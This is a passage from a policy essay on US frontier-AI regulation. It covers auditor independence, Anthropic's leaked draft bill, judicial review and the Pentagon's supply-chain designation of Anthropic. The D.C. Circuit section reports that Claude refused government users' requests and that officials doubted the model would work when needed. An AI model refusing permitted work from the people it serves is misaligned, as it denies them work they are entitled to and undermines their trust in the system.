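The bill deals fairly well with the risk that an IVO will find a problem and keep it inside the company. An IVO cannot be part of the developer, must send its report directly to the government, and must report an imminent danger within 72 hours of concluding that one exists. But an IVO that is reluctant to lose a client could delay that conclusion for weeks by continuing to gather evidence. It would be safer to require an early warning once the IVO has serious grounds for concern.

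The way IVOs are chosen most needs to change. The Under Secretary could keep a list of licensed IVOs and draw one for each developer by lottery, excluding any with a conflict of interest. Each IVO could serve for three years, because learning how a frontier developer works takes time, and the developer could dismiss it only for a reason the Under Secretary accepted. A lottery would also protect developers from officials. If the Under Secretary picked IVOs personally, a company that had annoyed the White House might get the most hostile one every time.

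Developers should pay into a common fund, and the fund should pay the IVOs at published rates. No company could then withhold the money after a bad report, just as no company can withhold the fee that funds American accounting standards.

The bill lets the Under Secretary order another assessment at any time to validate an IVO's findings. This is the bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's surprise measurements. But the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, so an official could never use the power, or use it against only one company. Repeating a random fifth of the IVOs' tests each year would treat developers alike and give IVOs a constant reason to be careful. The bill should also require a different team to repeat the tests, which it currently does not.

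The government also needs staff who can understand the reports. Under the bill, the registration fee that large developers pay covers only the cost of running the register, so the Under Secretary's technical staff would depend on whatever Congress provided each year. The 737 MAX case suggests that the office would also need a rule for disagreements. A political appointee who overruled the staff's view of an IVO's report should have to record the reasons.

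Penalties for a careless IVO are weak. The fines in the section on verification apply to developers, and the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. People who lost only property could not sue.

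The case for some immunity is reasonable. No insurer would cover a 50-person firm for its share of a trillion-dollar disaster, and without protection there might be no IVOs. But the bill removes almost all of their liability, which leaves an IVO with little to lose except its licence. Congress could instead cap liability at, say, several years of fees.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that would have removed even the licence. Anthropic representatives had been quietly pitching the bill to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

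Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft is more explicit about pay than the FRONTIER Act's section on independent verification organizations (IVOs). It would also have overridden state laws on third-party evaluation and made it harder for the government to stop a dangerous model.

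The main criticism of the evaluator system was that nobody would decide who was fit to be an evaluator. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Something close to this happened in Gujarat, even though auditors there needed a certificate. The draft kept the market in Hadfield and Clark's idea but omitted the licensing meant to discipline it.

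| | Gujarat's reformed audits | FRONTIER Act's IVOs | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits the auditor | The regulator certifies it | The Under Secretary licenses it | It registers and certifies itself |
| Who chooses it | Lottery | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Central fund | Developer | Developer |
| Can pay depend on a favourable result? | No | No ban in the bill; left to later rules | No |
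| Who repeats the work | Independent engineers, for a random 20% of readings | An IVO, if the Under Secretary orders it | Nobody, as far as reports show |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only view inside the company, so officials would have little other information if the evaluator missed something. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, argued that Congress should not override many state safety laws without creating a federal system that can change over time.

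Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on developers' security and with ways, missing from the FRONTIER Act, of handling models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. One could also defend registering evaluators without licensing them as a protection against political interference. The government had singled out Anthropic in June, and an official who licenses evaluators can deny a licence to any that treat a disfavoured company fairly. This is a real risk, but published criteria and a right to appeal would reduce it without letting evaluators approve themselves.

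Anthropic's account of the draft has changed. Its spokesperson first told Politico that the bill represented "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A few days later Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of Anthropic's policy framework into legislative language that a few congressional offices had wanted to see. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws and to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. That would allow some standards, but they could differ from state to state, and it would not create a federal licence.

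Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a post on 7 December, saying that he had not read the text and thought the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that Bullock had prompted the post by writing that Anthropic must now accept judgement on its actions. Amodei called the text less than a first draft and took responsibility for two mistakes, neither of which concerns the missing licence. The team had packaged the text to look like a complete bill and had made it override too much state law.

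It is hard to see how the text could be less than a first draft and also something Congress should act on. But the episode does not fit the usual accusation that leading developers want rules to keep out competitors, because cheap, undemanding evaluations would suit a newcomer as much as Anthropic. If this was an attempt at capture, it was the kind Carpenter calls corrosive, in which an industry weakens the rules for everyone in it.

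### Would auditors themselves protect incumbents?

A strict system could also help incumbents if IVOs were expensive or scarce. The cost alone is unlikely to keep many companies out. Suppose an assessment costs $30 million a year. A developer that has just reached the top tier's revenue threshold earns about $1.7 billion a year, so it would spend 1.8% of its revenue on the assessment. A technology giant would pay a far smaller share, but to be in this tier the developer must also have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so it can afford the fee.

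A shortage of IVOs would matter more. Cedar, the invented developer that was $200 million short of the top tier, would have 90 days to hire an IVO once it reached that tier. The bill delays the whole system until an IVO can take a client, but it offers no similar delay to a company that reaches the tier later. If the established developers had already booked every IVO, Cedar could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire one. Cedar might also be unwilling to show its unreleased models to a firm that had spent the previous month auditing OpenAI.

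Auditors may well be in short supply, because the bill's independence rule excludes many of the people who understand frontier models best. The bill lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, so a university laboratory that knows about biological weapons could contribute without learning to audit a whole company. But the conflict-of-interest rules cover subcontractors too.

Having few IVOs would also make it hard to punish them. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and since then four firms have audited most large American companies. Regulators now have good reason to hesitate before doing anything that might leave only three. If three IVOs covered every leading AI developer and the Under Secretary revoked one licence, several developers would need a new examiner, and the other two IVOs might not have enough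 staff to take them on. The threat of revocation, the bill's main penalty, would then be hard to believe.

The history of credit ratings suggests that if developers chose their own IVOs, each new one Congress licensed might make the others more lenient. Assigning IVOs by lottery and paying them from a common fund would largely avoid this. They would compete on accuracy for licences and a larger share of the work, and pleasing a developer would bring them no business. Decent pay should also attract new IVOs. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors volunteered than it could use.

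The fund could charge developers in proportion to revenue, so that the largest pay most of the cost. For companies like Cedar, the bill needs a clause that suspends the deadline until an IVO is available. Until then, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could examine the company's models. That way, a shortage of private auditors would not keep out a competitor or let a dangerous model go unchecked.

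## Courts, written reasons and limits on official discretion

Licensing an auditor, raising a threshold and suspending a model all depend on an official's judgement, which the official can use to help a friendly company or hurt an uncooperative one. Conflict-of-interest rules do little to prevent this, because the official may be seeking political loyalty, which disclosure forms don't cover. American law relies mainly on requiring officials to give written reasons that judges can review.

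### Reasons a judge can test

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the US Transportation Department ordered car makers to start fitting airbags or automatic seat belts in their 1982 models. Its safety agency cancelled the requirement in 1981, after Ronald Reagan took office promising to help the struggling car industry. The agency reasoned that nearly all makers would choose automatic belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. Insurers, who pay for injuries, sued. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

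Under the *State Farm* test, a decision is "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of opinion. Judges do not ask whether they would have made the same choice, so an agency that loses can write better reasons and reach the same result. After losing *State Farm*, however, the Department of Transportation changed its decision. In 1984 it issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection starting with 1987 models, unless enough states required seat belt use.

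Courts applying the test can catch a careless favour more easily than a well-documented one. Suppose the Under Secretary for AI Security raised the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold by 20% to help Cedar, the hypothetical developer just below it. The bill lists inflation and the changing cost of training among the reasons for raising a threshold, so the Under Secretary would probably win in court by showing that costs had also risen by 20%, whatever the real motive.

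Until 2024, judges also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, so a court would probably allow some latitude there. The bill doesn't expressly let the agency decide whether a small firm that fine-tunes an open model must count the original training run. A judge would decide that, and would probably know much less about fine-tuning than the agency does.

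*Loper Bright* makes it harder for a new president's officials to reinterpret a law to suit their friends. It also gives more influence to companies that can afford to argue about definitions. Two courts may disagree for years before a higher court decides.

Court review works much better against punishments than against favours. A company that receives an order has good reason to sue. If officials leave a favoured company alone, there may be nothing to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce a law. State attorneys general may not favour the same companies as federal officials, so there is good reason to let them bring cases too, as the FRONTIER Act does for those who opt in.

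### Checks before a rule takes effect

An agency must send a draft of any important rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. A 1993 executive order requires the agency to show that the rule's benefits justify its costs, and to provide a fuller analysis if the rule would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. The office normally has up to 90 days to review the draft. In February 2025, President Trump extended this review to independent agencies such as the SEC.

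Cost-benefit analysis can expose a rule that burdens competitors for little gain in safety, but it is hard to apply to rare disasters. A rule that costs $500 million a year and might prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance by at least 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. Officials who disliked the rule could assume a smaller reduction. It would be more honest to publish the break-even figure and let readers judge whether it is plausible.

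The reviewers work for the president, so they can restrain an agency but are a poor check on the White House. They also review rules but not orders against a single company.

Some agencies must consult small firms before they propose a rule. A 1996 law requires the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator to convene a panel when a planned rule is likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses. Congress added the consumer finance regulator in 2010. The panel, made up of officials from the agency, the White House and the government's small-business advocate, consults affected firms and reports within 60 days. An eight-person company that adapts an open model for hospitals could tell such a panel that it does not know whether an AI law covers it, before the agency has committed to a text.

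The Commerce Department does not have to hold these panels, and the FRONTIER Act would not change that. A panel would also take up a third of the bill's 180-day deadline. Even an agency that is required to hold panels can skip one by certifying that the rule will not significantly affect many small firms, which is tempting when the rule is aimed at large companies.

An expiry date forces Congress or an agency to justify a power again. Congress used one to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed on 1 January 1985. But renewal can become a habit, as with some of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, which were due to expire in 2005 and which Congress kept renewing until 2020. Companies also know when to lobby. Expiry dates best suit powers over individual companies, where abuse is a serious danger and officials can issue a new order if they still have grounds. They suit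 basic safety duties less well, because a deadlocked Congress could let those lapse by accident.

### The restrictions of June 2026

These checks did little when the government slowed the release of new models in June 2026. Export controls blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, and Silicon Valley leaders complained that the government was acting ad hoc. An earlier Trump order had described a voluntary review system, so the companies had some reason to expect milder treatment.

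The claim that the government went too far is hard to assess, since both companies wanted to sell their models and officials were alarmed by what recent models could do in a cyberattack. The complaint about procedure is stronger. The main export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including public comment and *State Farm* review. A judge would have even less to examine in the informal request to OpenAI, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal.

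### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic went to court over a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March. It rested on two statutes, and Anthropic had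 to challenge the designation under each in a different court.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do either. The company had argued openly about contract terms and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, and conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the wider ban on contractors.

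Lin applied the *State Farm* test and found that the official reasons looked like a pretext. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memo, which an official prepared one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. The statute also requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, and Lin found only boilerplate on that point. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

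Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The company had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

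Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the definition of "supply chain risk" depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings on the term's meaning can both be right.

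Lin and the majority also disagreed for reasons other than the wording of the statutes. Lin thought the government had retaliated against speech, while the majority thought it had reacted to a refused contract term. Lin held that the missing procedural steps might have changed the outcome. The majority called the lack of advance notice harmless, because Anthropic had responded to a later notice and Hegseth had rejected its arguments in June. That reasoning makes the right to early notice worth very little. An official who has publicly committed to a decision will usually reject later objections, and could then cite the rejection as proof that hearing them earlier would have made no difference.

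Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the statute as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling lets the government use a protection against foreign spies to coerce suppliers. Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

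The Pentagon needs to know that its software will work, and Lin agreed that it may choose its suppliers freely. It could have let the contract end. The further steps it took, above all trying to cut Anthropic off from other customers, are evidence that it wanted to punish the company. Government lawyers later narrowed their position, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work and even as a tool for writing military software, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A court case can thus restrain officials before any ruling by forcing them to say exactly what an order forbids.

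On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

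### Who acts first in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model before facing a court. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the government to first convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Suppose that on a Friday evening a government laboratory finds that Cedar's newest model will explain how to make a dangerous virus if a user words the request in a certain way. Part of that wording is already online. Cedar's engineers believe the model's instructions contain errors that would prevent anyone who followed them from making the virus.

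Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary could sign a provisional order that night, without a technical assessment. The Secretary could also skip warning Cedar, but would have to explain in writing why there was no time to do so. Violating the order could cost Cedar up to $10 million a day, and an employee who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years.

Cedar could ask the Secretary to rescind the order and get an answer within 14 days. It could also apply for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final determination. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires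 a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The model could therefore be off for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

Cedar could not ask a judge to review the provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would rule on whether the evidence supported it. The Secretary would not have to publish it either, although congressional committees would receive a copy within three days. A Secretary with a grudge could therefore take a product off the market for six weeks while a rival launched its own, and never have to defend the decision in court.

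The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The exception may not cover a company that accepts the power as valid but claims the Secretary used it to punish criticism. Anthropic won on such a claim in California. Judges might hear the claim anyway, because they are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims altogether, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

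The trigger for an order is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A Secretary could argue that any model with a foreseeable risk today poses a "present" one, even if the harm might be years away. Because the appeals court read "manipulate" broadly, drafters should not count on judges to add a limit that the text leaves out.

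Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would spend Friday night preparing a case. Reports on the draft gave few details of its procedure, but under ordinary federal rules a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days. The model might stay available for two more days, or longer if officials hesitated to show a court secret evidence or the judge could not follow the virology. The judge might also refuse the order, because it is hard to prove a disaster is imminent before anyone has tried to cause one. The benefit is that a Secretary who merely wanted to hurt Cedar would first have to persuade an independent judge.

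Suppose, using invented numbers, that Cedar earns $10 million a day from the model. If the laboratory's warning is right, each day of availability carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. Going to court first would then add two days of expected losses, or $200 million. If the warning is wrong, acting first would cost Cedar $150 million, assuming it applies for rescission the next day and waits 14 days for an honest answer. On these figures, acting first is better if such warnings are right more than 43% of the time.

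If a judge had to review the order within three days, a false alarm would cost Cedar only $30 million, and acting first would be better if more than 13% of warnings were right. The speed of the review matters as much as who acts first. Congress could let the Secretary act alone for 72 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The Secretary could then stop Cedar's model on Friday night, but a vindictive order would last no more than three days.

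FRONTIER has one strong protection that any version should keep. It forbids every federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own process, and it lets developers sue if officials try. Had it been law in June, Anthropic could have used it against the export controls if officials had relied on such a risk. But officials could avoid the clause by citing a different danger, such as foreign espionage. The clause would also not cover the Pentagon's designation, because the stated worry was that Claude might not work.

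### Who can dismiss the regulator

For most of a century, Congress tried to protect some regulators from politics by limiting the president's power to fire them. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission. A president could dismiss its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these, and she sued. Gadinis's warning about presidential control of an AI regulator is based on the Court's June 2026 ruling in her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*.

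Congress can still give an AI regulator several members and fixed terms, but a president who dislikes a vote can dismiss the member who cast it. Adding job protection for the Under Secretary to the FRONTIER Act would probably not help, since courts are unlikely to enforce it for an official with such broad powers. Gadinis finds the same weakness in other plans, including Senator John Thune's plan for an office that could block a model's release and Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a new cabinet agency. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

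A respectable argument for presidential control is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Members of the Civil Aeronautics Board also had the same job protection as those of the Federal Trade Commission, and it did not make the board impartial. Still, a president can now remove any regulator who treats a disfavoured company fairly. This makes safeguards that do not depend on an official's courage, such as assigning auditors by lottery, more important.

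### Does review slow everything down?

Court review does harm if it makes agencies so afraid of losing that they write rules slowly or give up on them. Legal scholars call this ossification, and many have treated it as an established fact.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined the claim in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), using the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990. During that period, judges became much stricter, and Congress and presidents added new procedures. If the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules and taken longer over them. The Yackees found that it kept issuing many rules, most of them quite quickly, and judged the evidence for ossification weak.

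The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the thesis concerns important and controversial rules, which are a small share of the total. A department could issue hundreds of routine rules promptly while a few major ones took years. Counting finished rules also misses those that officials never attempted. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the agency in the *State Farm* case largely turned from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars, an approach judges were more willing to uphold.

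Both sides may be right about different rules. The first federal rules on frontier AI would be important, technical and expensive for companies with excellent lawyers, so they would be more like Pierce's rules than the Interior Department's average rule. Court review could well delay them. But abolishing review would be a poor response, because the Pentagon case shows how quickly officials can act against one company when they do not expect to explain themselves. Deadlines for courts, like those in the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, would address the delay more directly.

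### Who can afford to sue

Anthropic could litigate in two courts at once. It won a temporary order in California within three weeks of filing. It lost in Washington after six and a half months on an accelerated schedule, even though more than a dozen groups had filed briefs supporting it. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case was pending. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic had told the California court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

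A start-up might not survive that long. Suppose it earns $2 million a month, half of it from defence contractors, spends all of it, and has $5 million in the bank. If the contractors left and it could not cut its costs, it would run out of money in five months, even without legal fees. Officials would not need to win the case, and the start-up would know that when it decided whether to refuse their demands.

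A federal law lets small businesses recover legal fees from the government, but only after they win and if the government's position was not "substantially justified". It excludes companies worth more than $7 million, so a start-up that had just raised $20 million from investors would probably not qualify. Trade associations can sue on behalf of their members, but they may avoid cases that divide those members, such as a challenge to a rule that helps the largest and hurts the rest.

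Congress could raise the $7 million limit for challenges to AI rules and orders, and let courts suspend an order more readily when delay alone would put the company challenging it out of business. A right to appeal is already useful to a developer the size of Anthropic, but it helps a small developer only if the company gets a hearing before it runs out of money.
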